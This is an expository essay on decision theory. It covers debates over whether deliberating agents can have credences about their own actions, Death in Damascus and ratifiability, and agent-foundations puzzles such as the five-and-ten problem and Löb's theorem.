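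The weak thesis is easier to accept, since an agent that is certain it will take the bus seems to have nothing left to decide. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) prefers a weaker version, which requires only that every option be compatible with what the agent is certain of. This is weaker because an event can have zero probability and still be possible, as when a fair coin lands heads on every toss of an endless series. The agent can also be certain that it will take one of the options.

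Wolfgang Spohn, who argued for the strong thesis in 1977, and Levi both think that an agent could have credences about its present options without contradicting itself, but that these credences would have no useful role in its deliberation. Critics often read the thesis as a charge of incoherence, but Levi says that neither he nor Spohn makes this charge without further assumptions. Levi adds that an agent shouldn't set fair betting rates on its own options and treat those rates as its credences.

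### Betting on one's own action

A common way to measure someone's credence is to offer bets. A person whose credence in rain is 0.4 should be willing to pay up to $4 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, or up to $2 for one that pays $5. Only the ratio of the price to the prize matters, and the ratio at which the person would take either side of the bet is her *betting rate*. Spohn pointed out that bets on an agent's own options don't work like this.

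Suppose option A is worth 100 to an agent and option B is worth 95. Without a bet, it would do A. Someone then offers it a bet that costs 4 and pays 10 if it does B. By taking the bet and doing B, the agent gets 95 + 10 − 4 = 101, which is better than A.

| Price | Prize if it does B | Price ÷ prize | B with the bet | Takes the bet? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 101 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 98 | No |
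| 94 | 100 | 0.94 | 101 | Yes |

The first two bets have the same ratio of price to prize, but the agent takes one and declines the other. It also takes the third, though a bet on rain at the same terms would be bad for anyone less than 94% sure of rain. The agent takes a bet when the prize exceeds the price by more than 5, the amount by which it prefers A, so its choices reveal its preferences and not how likely it thought B was.

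Rabinowicz objects that the agent has a reason to bet only if it is confident of doing B afterwards. If it bet and then did A, it would end up with 96. To be sure of doing B, it would have to be sure of its own rationality, but then B would have a probability of one, which the weak thesis forbids. He therefore repairs the argument by assuming only that the agent finds it likely that it would bet and then do B. The offer then makes B more likely, so the agent's response can't measure the credence it had before the offer.

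This doesn't show that the agent had no credence before. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) gives the example of his own high confidence that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had bet a million dollars on it, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. Nobody would infer that he had no credence about falling asleep before the bet. In both cases the bet changes the credence it is supposed to measure.

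Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't cause the disturbance. The agent commits itself to trading a bet on B at a set price, without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. If its credence in B is 0.4 and the prize is 10, buying and selling at a price of 4 both have an expected value of zero. At a price of 5, buying would lose 1 on average, so an agent that guards against the worse case refuses. It accepts only at 4, which reveals its credence. The commitment gives it no motive to do B or to avoid it, provided it has no idea which side it will be on. Rabinowicz's proposal makes sense of a betting rate for one's own option, but it is not a practical way to find one because, as he admits, people are rarely so ignorant.

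### Must a rational agent expect to act rationally?

In Levi's own argument, the agent chooses its action and its bet together. Suppose A is still worth 100 and B is worth 95, and someone offers a bet that pays 10 if the agent does A. Doing A and taking the bet gives the agent 110 minus the price, so it loses nothing by betting at any price up to 10. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1. If this rate is also its credence, the agent is certain that it will do A, and by the weak thesis B was never an option. The same reasoning would remove everything except the best options from any list, so a rule of rational choice would never exclude an option. Levi thinks such a rule must sometimes do so, and he therefore gives up the agent's credences about what it will do.

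Rabinowicz replies that an agent can want a package without wanting each part of it. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to pull out and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will pull out. Similarly, paying 10 for the bet makes sense only together with doing A. Levi answers that the agent cannot have such doubts while deliberating, because the whole package is one of its options. In his view, an agent that considers the bet separately, as a spectator would, is not deliberating about A.

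Levi seems right about the case he describes, but a betting rate that comes from choosing the package isn't evidence of how likely the agent thought A was before it chose. Levi says that his conclusion depends on equating the rate with a credence, and a critic can refuse to equate them.

Hájek rejects another step by arguing that an agent can be certain it will choose the best option without yet knowing which option that is. For example, a chess program could have the information that it always plays the move its search rates highest, and still give several moves a substantial probability until the search ends. Levi could reply that he means an ideally rational agent, which sees the best option immediately. Hájek answers that such an agent wouldn't deliberate at all, so its rationality would be what crowds out deliberation. He also denies that being certain of a choice removes the other options,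 since a diner who is sure she will order red wine is still able to order white.

### Is an unused probability harmless?

Spohn argued more simply that an agent chooses the option it likes best, however probable that option is, so a model of its decision doesn't need the probability. For Jeffrey's theory, the invariance result supports him, since any positive act credences give the same ranking of options.

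Rabinowicz replies that Spohn would have to show that the probabilities do harm. Suppose a traveller has taken the bus on nine of the last ten mornings and goes to bed with a credence of 0.9 that he will take it tomorrow. If the strong thesis is true, he has to give up this credence when he starts thinking about the journey, although he has no new evidence against it. The credence might save him time, because he could skip evaluating an unattractive option that he is unlikely to choose.

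Rabinowicz offers defenders of the thesis a more moderate version, in which one part of the mind forms beliefs and another makes choices. The first part keeps the 0.9, and the second doesn't consult it. A programmer could easily build this by storing the forecast where the routine that ranks the options can't read it.

Removing act credences altogether is harder, because other credences depend on them. In the walk-or-bus example, with its on-time figures of 0.6 and 0.9, an agent whose overall credence in being on time is 0.75 must have this credence in taking the bus:

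P(bus) = (0.75 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.5

An agent with no credence in taking the bus therefore can't have a credence in being on time. Spohn and Levi both accept this, but Hájek thinks it makes their view much less attractive. In one of his examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On Spohn and Levi's view, he can't have a credence about whether she will worry until he has chosen. An artificial agent under the same restriction can compare taking the bus with walking, but it can't tell the person waiting for it how likely it is to be on time.

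Hájek also complains that act credences would vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, and that neither change would be a response to evidence. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers a new clue, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During the afternoon it would be misleading to say that she is 75% sure, and she has no new figure yet. So a gap in someone's credences needn't be irrational. But Marple's gap exists only because she thinks slowly, so it doesn't explain why deliberation in particular should produce one. Liu and Price argue for that separately.

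James Joyce agrees that an agent's credences about her own acts don't help to justify a choice, but he thinks they are part of the explanation of how deliberation leads to action. An agent who regards an act as under her control must be certain that she will do it if she decides to. Joyce argues that if she has this conditional belief, along with the beliefs about her own decisions that lead her to act, she must also have a credence in doing the act.

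Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, reply that the conditional belief doesn't require the unconditional one if conditional probability is basic. They find this view in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that someone deliberating can have a degree of belief in q given p, where p is an action they could take, without a definite degree of belief in p, "p not being an intellectual problem". Ramsey's view is very close to the design that keeps beliefs under a supposition and gives the supposition no probability.

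### Freedom and self-prediction

Some people accept the strong thesis because they feel that an agent can't both regard a choice as free and predict it. Jennie Louise considered an argument of this kind in 2009. Someone who deliberates about an action assumes that she can act on her reasons, but predicting the action seems to treat the agent as an object that outside causes push around. A person who did both at once would be assuming both that she is an agent and that she isn't.

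Hájek answers that the argument would also rule out other people's predictions of a free choice. A friend can expect you to order red wine and still think that the choice is yours. He may have predicted your order by imagining your reasons. If he can predict your choice without denying your freedom, it is unclear why you can't.

Huw Price has argued that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she is going to choose. Hájek thinks she has plenty, because she knows what she chose before in similar situations and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect.

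Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, takes a position between these two. He accepts that the evidence exists but thinks a deliberating agent is entitled to ignore it. He holds that the agent's beliefs about the acts immediately open to her are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create new evidence, which outweighs the old. Suppose that becoming confident he will walk helps cause the traveller to walk. Then his record of taking the bus on nine of ten mornings gives him no reason to distrust that confidence.

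Self-prediction can also be self-defeating. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy and a rebellious subject called Bob. If the machine shows Bob a probability of at least 50% that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it shows him a lower probability, he does. No probability it could show him would favour what he then does. The same would be true of Bob's own forecasts if he were good at predicting himself and always did the opposite of what he predicted.

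The example doesn't establish the strong thesis, because it shows only that Bob's forecast would be wrong, not that he couldn't have one. But it casts doubt on Joyce's claim that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" or "I am unlikely to do this" to "I should do it". Suppose Bob values walking at 6 and the bus at 7, and gets 2 extra for surprising himself. If he expects to take the bus, walking is better by 8 to 7, but if he expects to walk, the bus is better by 9 to 6. His act credences change the ranking because he cares about them. The invariance result doesn't cover him because it assumed that the utilities stay fixed.

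### Looking through the question

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price base their main argument on the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she normally looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. She answers the question about her belief by answering a question about the weather. Moran calls this *transparency*. It applies only to her own present beliefs. To find out what she believed yesterday, or what her brother believes, she has to look for evidence about her past state of mind or his.

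According to Moran, intentions are transparent in the same way. When someone who hasn't decided is asked what she is going to do, she considers what would be best. Once she has decided, she knows what she will do from having made the decision, not from studying her own habits.

Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks him whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. He can only respond by deciding about the toast, so he has no separate forecast to give her.

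Liu and Price admit that the guest could have a phone that predicts his breakfast from his past orders. But they don't count the phone's probability as his credence, because the phone isn't responsible for his choice. Their conclusion therefore depends on what counts as part of the agent. A program might have one component that forecasts its behaviour and another that chooses. On their view, the forecasting component is like the phone, while someone with a broader idea of an agent would say that the program has an act credence. The transparency argument gives a good reason not to settle a choice by forecasting it, but no reason why the system can't contain the forecast.

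Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce regards an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so for him a half-formed intention to take the bus involves a credence. Ramsey and Levi reserve "belief" for states that respond to evidence in the usual way, and intentions don't. Both sides agree that someone making a choice doesn't work out what she will do the way an observer would. Liu and Price suggest that the debate may have lasted so long because nothing significant depends on it.

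Katia Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, disagrees that it is so shallow. She accepts that Hájek refutes some of the arguments for the thesis, but says that he overlooks its most plausible version and a deep puzzle behind it. In her version, people who are deliberating can't rationally take into account evidence about what they are likely to do. This version concerns how a choice should be made, and some choices will differ depending on whether it is true.

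### Death in Damascus

The best-known example is a problem Gibbard and Harper took from an old story. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him they have an appointment tomorrow. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago, names the city where a predictor expected the man to be. The man will die if he is in that city tomorrow and survive if he isn't. He can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo.

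Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever city the man chooses, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. Let p be his credence that he will be in Damascus. His credence that Death will be there is then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The book is already written, so a causal theorist treats Death's location as fixed while supposing each option. If the man goes to Aleppo, he survives if Death is in Damascus. If he stays, he survives if Death is in Aleppo. Hence

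U(Damascus) = 0.9 − 0.8p

U(Aleppo) = 0.1 + 0.8p

| Credence in Damascus (p) | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) | Causal ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Damascus first |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Damascus first |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Aleppo first |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Aleppo first |

Whichever city the man thinks he will choose, the other one looks better, because his credence about his own choice moves the causal values of the two cities in opposite directions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence moved both causal values by the same amount, so taking both boxes stayed $1,000 ahead.

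A causal theorist can't avoid p by starting from the man's credence about where Death will be, because that credence determines p. If it is 0.74, then p must be (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8. Hájek uses this sort of dependence to argue that causal decision theory needs act credences, since without them the agent would have no credences in the relevant dependency hypotheses. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* makes a similar point about agents that evaluate actions with the do-operator. These agents' background beliefs don't change when they suppose an action, so they seem to need a prior probability for each city.

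Levi would draw the opposite conclusion. He says Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem if deliberation crowds out prediction. A causal theorist has a good answer to this, because taking both boxes is better even if p doesn't exist. There is no such answer in Damascus, because which city is better depends on where Death is.

### Deliberating until the probabilities settle

Brian Skyrms proposed in 1990 that an agent deliberates by repeatedly revising its act credences. The agent starts undecided, calculates the expected utility of each option, and becomes more confident that it will take the options whose expected utility is above its current average. It then recalculates with the new credences. In the walk-or-bus example, this continues until the agent is practically certain that it will take the bus.

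The process ends differently in the Damascus case. One simple rule of this kind adds the amount by which the better option exceeds the average to the credence in that option, then rescales the credences to add up to 1. Suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.8 in staying. The average is (0.8 × 0.26) + (0.2 × 0.74) = 0.356, and Aleppo exceeds it by 0.384. His credence in Aleppo becomes (0.2 + 0.384) / 1.384, or about 0.42.

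| Round | Credence in Damascus | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The credence approaches 0.5, where the options are equally good and the agent has no reason to change it. Such a point is an *equilibrium*, and it needn't be at 0.5. If the journey to Aleppo reduces utility by 0.2, then U(Aleppo) is 0.8p − 0.1, and the two options are equally good at p = 0.625.

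Joyce gives a reason for the man to go through all this instead of acting on his first calculation. Under his principle of Full Information, quoted in *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, an agent should act on its utility estimates only if they take account of all the freely available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. At p = 0.8, the first calculation favours Aleppo. Once the man notices that he now leans towards Aleppo, he has new evidence about where Death expects him, so the calculation is out of date. At equilibrium, calculating again gives him no new evidence.

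The man still has to be in one city tomorrow, and theorists disagree about how he gets from even credences to an action. Frank Arntzenius holds that deliberation ends in a *mixed decision*, which consists of the settled probabilities. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many such cases this proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's alternative.

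Joyce (2012) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that the man may pick either city, since they are equally good when he picks. If he picks Damascus, he will then expect to find Death there and wish he had picked Aleppo. Joyce accepts this because he thinks an agent can rationally do something it knows it will regret, as long as the act maximizes causal expected utility by beliefs that reflect all the evidence about what its acts are likely to cause.

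More seriously, the equilibrium value of 0.5 is a poor forecast. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so the man should give himself only a 0.1 probability of surviving, whichever city he picks. In Arif Ahmed's version of the case, the man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city, and the predictor can't predict the coin. Half of those who pay survive, compared with a tenth of those who don't. But a causal agent at equilibrium already values each city at 0.5, so it won't pay anything for the coin. *Dicing with death* defends causal decision theory by pointing out that the agent's leanings change the probabilities. Yet it finds that deliberation seems to settle only where the agent is exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

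A causal theorist can correctly say that the man who refuses the coin makes no mistake about what his choice causes, but the man also knows that people who reason as he does usually die. This is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem, and revising p doesn't resolve it. It does stop the causal agent from acting on a credence that its own calculation has made out of date.

Causal theorists still use this feature of their theory. Fusco (2023) defends it against a formal proof by Adam Elga, partly by tracing how causal values depend on what the agent is inclined to decide. She also considers the sense in which the laws of nature are predictors of an agent's choice, which makes cases like Ahmed's bet on raising one's arm more like Death in Damascus.

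### Jeffrey's ratifiability

In the 1983 edition of his book, Jeffrey proposed another way to deal with the effect of a decision on the agent's beliefs: an agent should make only *ratifiable* decisions. To test an option, the agent supposes that it has finally decided on it, and asks whether carrying it out would still look at least as good as doing something else. The test distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it.

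In Newcomb's problem, an agent expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one, whether it supposes that it has decided to take one or both. Only the decision to take both is ratifiable, so Jeffrey could recommend it without adopting causal decision theory.

The test doesn't use the agent's present credence about what it will decide, because the agent evaluates each decision as if it were final. But the test does need some probabilities for actions. To compare the two acts by conditional probability, the agent must be able to condition on deciding to take one box and then taking both, so it must allow some chance that it won't carry out its decision. An agent that is certain its decisions always take effect, as Joyce requires of an agent in control, gives this combination zero probability, which leaves the conditional probability undefined.

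In Damascus, no pure decision is ratifiable. If the man supposes that he has decided to stay, staying gives him a 0.1 chance of survival and leaving gives him 0.9. If he supposes that he has decided to leave, the figures are reversed. Schwarz objects to theories that offer no further guidance here. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions should cover cases where no option is ratifiable. He has the same worry about theories that specify only what an agent should believe about its own future act, since they don't connect its beliefs and desires with its behaviour.

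This demand is fair when the design is for a program, because a program has to output something. Its designer could add a rule that picks an option at random, using the equilibrium probabilities. In the symmetrical case, the program then survives half the time if the predictor can't foresee the draw. If the predictor can, the rule only breaks the tie.

### Ranking the cities without p

An evidential agent can evaluate its options without p. Whether it stays in Damascus or goes to Aleppo, the probability that Death is in the city it chooses, given that choice, is 0.9. Both options are therefore worth 0.1 for every p strictly between zero and one, and also at zero and one if conditional probability is basic. The agent is indifferent, and its ranking doesn't change while it deliberates. It will pay any price below 0.4 for the unpredictable coin. If the journey costs 0.2, it prefers staying in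 Damascus to going to Aleppo.

Soares and Levinstein (2017) get a similar result in *Cheating Death in Damascus* from their own functional decision theory. Their agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure had a particular output, not only what would follow from its physical action. If the predictor worked by modelling that procedure, the prediction changes along with the supposed output, so each city again offers a 0.1 chance of survival.

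A causal theorist will say that both theories get rid of p by letting the agent's supposed choice change its view of a book written weeks ago. The man's travel plans can't alter the book, so the causal calculation holds Death's location fixed and needs a credence about where Death is. Anyone convinced by this reasoning has to either accept the act credence that comes with it or find another source for the credence about Death's location.

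In Skyrms's process, p rises and falls during deliberation with the values of the options, not with outside evidence. This suggests that p might be more like a half-formed intention than a forecast. Levi could perhaps accept p if it were called that. But the causal ranking of the two cities would still depend on p, whatever its name.

The strong thesis therefore doesn't hold as a rule for every agent. An agent may have credences about its present options and still rank the options without using those credences. Jeffrey's theory allows this when the options are specific enough and the agent doesn't care about its own predictions. A designer who follows such a theory can leave the credences out, though the agent will then lack some forecasts. A designer who follows a causal theory can leave them out in Newcomb's problem but not in Death in Damascus.

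## What goes wrong when a program reasons about its own action?

A program that has no credences about its own acts can still find out what it will do. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input, so its choice is a mathematical fact, like the value of 7 × 8. If it can read its own code, it may be able to prove which option it will take. Taking any other option is then logically impossible, just as 7 × 8 cannot be 54.

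Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a theory of choice for such programs needs counterpossibles. Some are easy to understand. For example, people can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose answer is easy to check were also easy to solve), and this would still make sense after a proof that P ≠ NP. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so logic alone can't separate sensible counterpossibles from silly ones.

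### The material conditional

The simplest conditional in logic is the *material conditional*, written P → Q. It is false when P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise.

| P | Q | P → Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

The last two rows cause the trouble, because a material conditional with a false first part is true whether its second part is true or false. Anna Salamon's *Decision Theory* quotes an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about a piece of butter that someone ate yesterday and nobody ever heated. "The butter was heated to 150°F → it melted" is true, and so is "the butter was heated to 150°F → it did not melt". Someone who wonders what would have happened if the butter had been heated needs a kind of conditional that makes only the first statement true.

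A program that reasons by mathematical proof works with material conditionals. If it takes $5, then "I take $10 → I get $0" and "I take $10 → I get a million dollars" are both true. Researchers call a conditional like this a *spurious counterfactual* when a program uses it to judge an option. Here "counterfactual" means the conditional, not the supposed option or the distribution over outcomes.

### The five-and-ten problem

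*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, yet chooses wrongly. The agent and the universe are both programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The universe program returns the amount the agent takes. Below, *act* stands for the agent's output and *pay* for the universe's.

The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

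(act = 5 → pay = x) and (act = 10 → pay = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none, it takes the $10. This looks safe, since $5 is never really the better choice. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

To see why, let P be the statement

(act = 5 → pay = 5) and (act = 10 → pay = 0)

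1. Suppose that P has a proof within the agent's reach.
2. The agent then finds a proof that favours the $5, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe program returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is a material conditional with a false first part, and it is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The agent knows both programs, so it can go through these steps itself and prove the fifth line. This would be harmless if nothing showed that P is provable, but Löb's theorem does.

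### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It applies to proof systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), it can also prove P. The □ here means "is provable" and is unrelated to the box in A □→ O.

A trustworthy system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising because one would expect it to prove □P → P for every P.

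The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

1. If S is provable, then so is □S → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If S is provable, then □S is provable too, because the system can check its own proofs.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
4. By assumption, the system can prove □P → P. So if S is provable, P is true.
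5. The last line is S itself, so the system has now proved S.
6. It can therefore prove □S, and from □S and the fourth line it can prove P.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what this argument needs besides self-reference: the system can combine proofs, can prove that it has proved something, and has these abilities for every statement it proves. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions about what an agent believes. The paper shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the theorem.

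Löb's theorem applies only if the system proves □P → P, not whenever □P → P is true. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle based on this distinction. "2 = 1" has no proof, so "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" is true because its first part is false. Anyone who thinks the theorem requires only that truth will conclude that 2 = 1.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has a proof of □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can prove P, so it takes the $5, which makes P true. The agent makes no logical error, but it mistakenly treats "act = 10 → pay = 0" as information about what the $10 is worth, when the conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5. Thinking for longer won't help, since the agent has no false belief to discover.

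People can make equally odd predictions about options they reject. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her absurd prediction does no harm because it is about the worse option, while the program's is about the better one.

### Assumptions behind the spurious proof

The agent must know its own code and the universe's, and its proof system must meet the conditions for Löb's theorem. The agent must also treat a material conditional as a statement of what would happen if it took an option.

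The search must also be long enough. A real program can't check every possible proof, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses one that Andrew Critch proved in 2019. Roughly, suppose the system can prove, for every large enough limit k, that a statement is true if it has a proof of length k or less. Then, once k is large enough, such a proof exists. The paper's version requires that the system can verify any proof with a verification whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the original.

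Löb's theorem can also lead to good results. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, the theorem ensures that each copy finds this proof, so both cooperate, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent. A designer who weakened the proof system to block the theorem would also lose this cooperation.

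The remaining assumption concerns which proof the program acts on. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly rigged, since it takes the $5 if it finds any suitable proof and takes the $10 only by default. A fairer program would keep the first conditional it proves about each option's payoff, then take the option with the larger payoff. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that this program can fail too, but only if it can prove that, if "act = 10 → pay = 0" has a proof, it will find that proof before a proof of any other payoff for the $10. Otherwise, it can't infer from the existence of a proof that it will find that proof and act on it. If that inference always worked, the program could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

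Benson-Tilsen works out exactly what such a program does. It has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement is provable, and it tests the possible payoffs for each option in a fixed order. Its choice then depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it tests first for each option. The first test matters because if the program can prove it won't take an option, every conditional about that option is provable, and it stops at the first one. For the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the $10, his theorem gives these results:

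| First payoff tested for the $5 | First payoff tested for the $10 | Program takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| Any | 5 or 10 | $10 |

Another natural order is to look for the shortest proofs first. This works in the simple problem because it is very easy to prove that taking $10 pays 10. But Vladimir Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, points out that it stops working if the universe program does a long calculation before it returns the 10. A spurious proof may then be much shorter than a genuine one, which has to follow the calculation, because it can show that the agent never gets that far.

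Slepnev also describes an agent that doesn't search for proofs itself. Another program gives it a proof that some action is best, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. The other program can use Löb's theorem to construct a valid proof that leads the agent to take the worse action. Checking validity doesn't protect the agent here because the other program chooses which proof it sees.

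### Keeping the agent from knowing its choice

Spurious proofs work by establishing that the agent won't take some option. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to prevent this. Before the agent evaluates anything, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take a given option, and if it can, it takes that option immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the proof system proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof, because it would then take the option and make the proof's conclusion false. The rule therefore prevents the agent from ruling out any of its options, even though it is never triggered.

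A program can get the same protection by testing the best payoffs first. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "act = 10 → pay = 10", since a false statement implies anything. It would find this conditional first and take the $10, contradicting the proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that in his model, the program is guaranteed to make the best choice, whatever the true payoffs are, only if it starts with the best possible payoff for every option.

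Soares and Fallenstein use a best-first search in their own formal theory and find that it doesn't work for judging other programs. Suppose a program has the options High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code says "return Low". Arithmetic proves that it doesn't return Med, and therefore proves "it returns Med → the payoff is 3". If the search checks Med before High, it reports Med as the best option. The program being judged has no rule that would derive a contradiction from this proof.

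*Third-person counterfactuals* handles this case with a stricter test, under which an option leads to an outcome only if the system proves the conditional and does *not* prove that the program won't take the option. For the program that always returns Low, this test leaves undetermined what Med would have led to. That is better than a wrong answer, but even the stricter test can fail.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where it does. Option 2 gives the agent 5. Option 1 gives it 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as mathematicians believe, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves "I take option 1 → I get 10".

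If the agent took option 1, arithmetic would contain that proof. It could then also prove that the agent takes option 1, that the payoff is 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So arithmetic proves "I take option 1 → I get 0", and the agent takes the 5. Arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent avoids option 1, because that would also amount to proving its own consistency. The bad conditional therefore passes the test, and Nesov's rule wouldn't change the agent's choice. The agent has judged option 1 by what would happen if arithmetic were inconsistent, since its code selects option 1 only in that case.

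Benson-Tilsen has other reservations about the rule. The agent deliberately damages its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version tells the agent to take any option it gives probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

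The rule requires the agent to be uncertain about its action, but only in the sense that it has no proof of what it will do. It doesn't need to assign a credence to any option, so the rule is compatible with a design without act credences.

### Uncertainty and random exploration

A real agent can never be completely sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This gives every option a positive probability and avoids dividing by zero, but the agent's beliefs about what would follow from each option can still be unreasonable. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that is almost certain it will take the worse of two options and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. Suppose the better option is worth 10, the worse one is worth 5, and damaged circuits reduce the payoff by 8. The agent reasons that if it takes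 the better option, it must have been hit, so it expects only 10 − 8 = 2. It therefore takes the worse option and remains certain that this was the right choice. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is 95% sure it is facing the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof within that 95%.

One possible approach is *epsilon-exploration*, which forces the agent to take each option at random with some small probability. If the agent faces the five-and-ten problem 1,000 times and takes the $5 1% of the time, it sees the result of that choice about ten times. It earns $9.95 a round on average instead of $10, a small loss in exchange for realistic beliefs.

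The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. It could also go back to proving things about those choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule much like Nesov's, under which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. Here the agent does need to be uncertain in the probabilistic sense.

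Exploration also has a problem that more rounds won't fix. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a one-off is worth punishing. But if the agent concludes that stealing works and adopts it as a policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire the agent. The agent learned correctly how unpredictable thefts turn out, but that doesn't apply to thefts it chooses for a reason.

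The researcher Jessica Taylor has described a view that relies on uncertainty in a different way. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. While choosing, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider which consequences each action would guarantee, as long as that action is still open as far as it knows. It then picks the action with the best guarantee. Once it knows what it did, the conditionals about its other options become trivially true, and it no longer needs them.

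This view avoids impossible worlds, because an agent never has to suppose something it knows to be false. But as Taylor points out, it makes it difficult to criticize another program's choice. If a faster program already knows what a slower one will do, all the conditionals about the slower one's other options are trivial for the faster program, so it can't use them to judge whether the slower one chose well. The view also doesn't prevent spurious proofs. If the agent becomes sure of its action too early, it faces the five-and-ten problem again, so it still needs something like Nesov's rule.

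In a discussion of *On decision-prediction fixed points*, one participant objected that counterfactuals don't require uncertainty, since someone who knows exactly how a chess program will move can still ask what would happen if it moved differently. The post's author replied that for a reasoner who can deduce everything, the question assumes a contradiction. The objection is right about chess, because the rules determine the result of any move regardless of which program chose it. It is less convincing when the program's code also affects the outcome, as when the opponent has read that code.

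### A different action from a different program

Taylor came to prefer an alternative in which supposing a different action means supposing different source code. In her example, a robot learns that its code is "A" and then does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X, as it must. If the robot supposes that A produced Y on those observations, it is supposing something impossible. Taylor thinks it should instead suppose that its code was different, say "B", and that it would then have seen B when it looked at its code.

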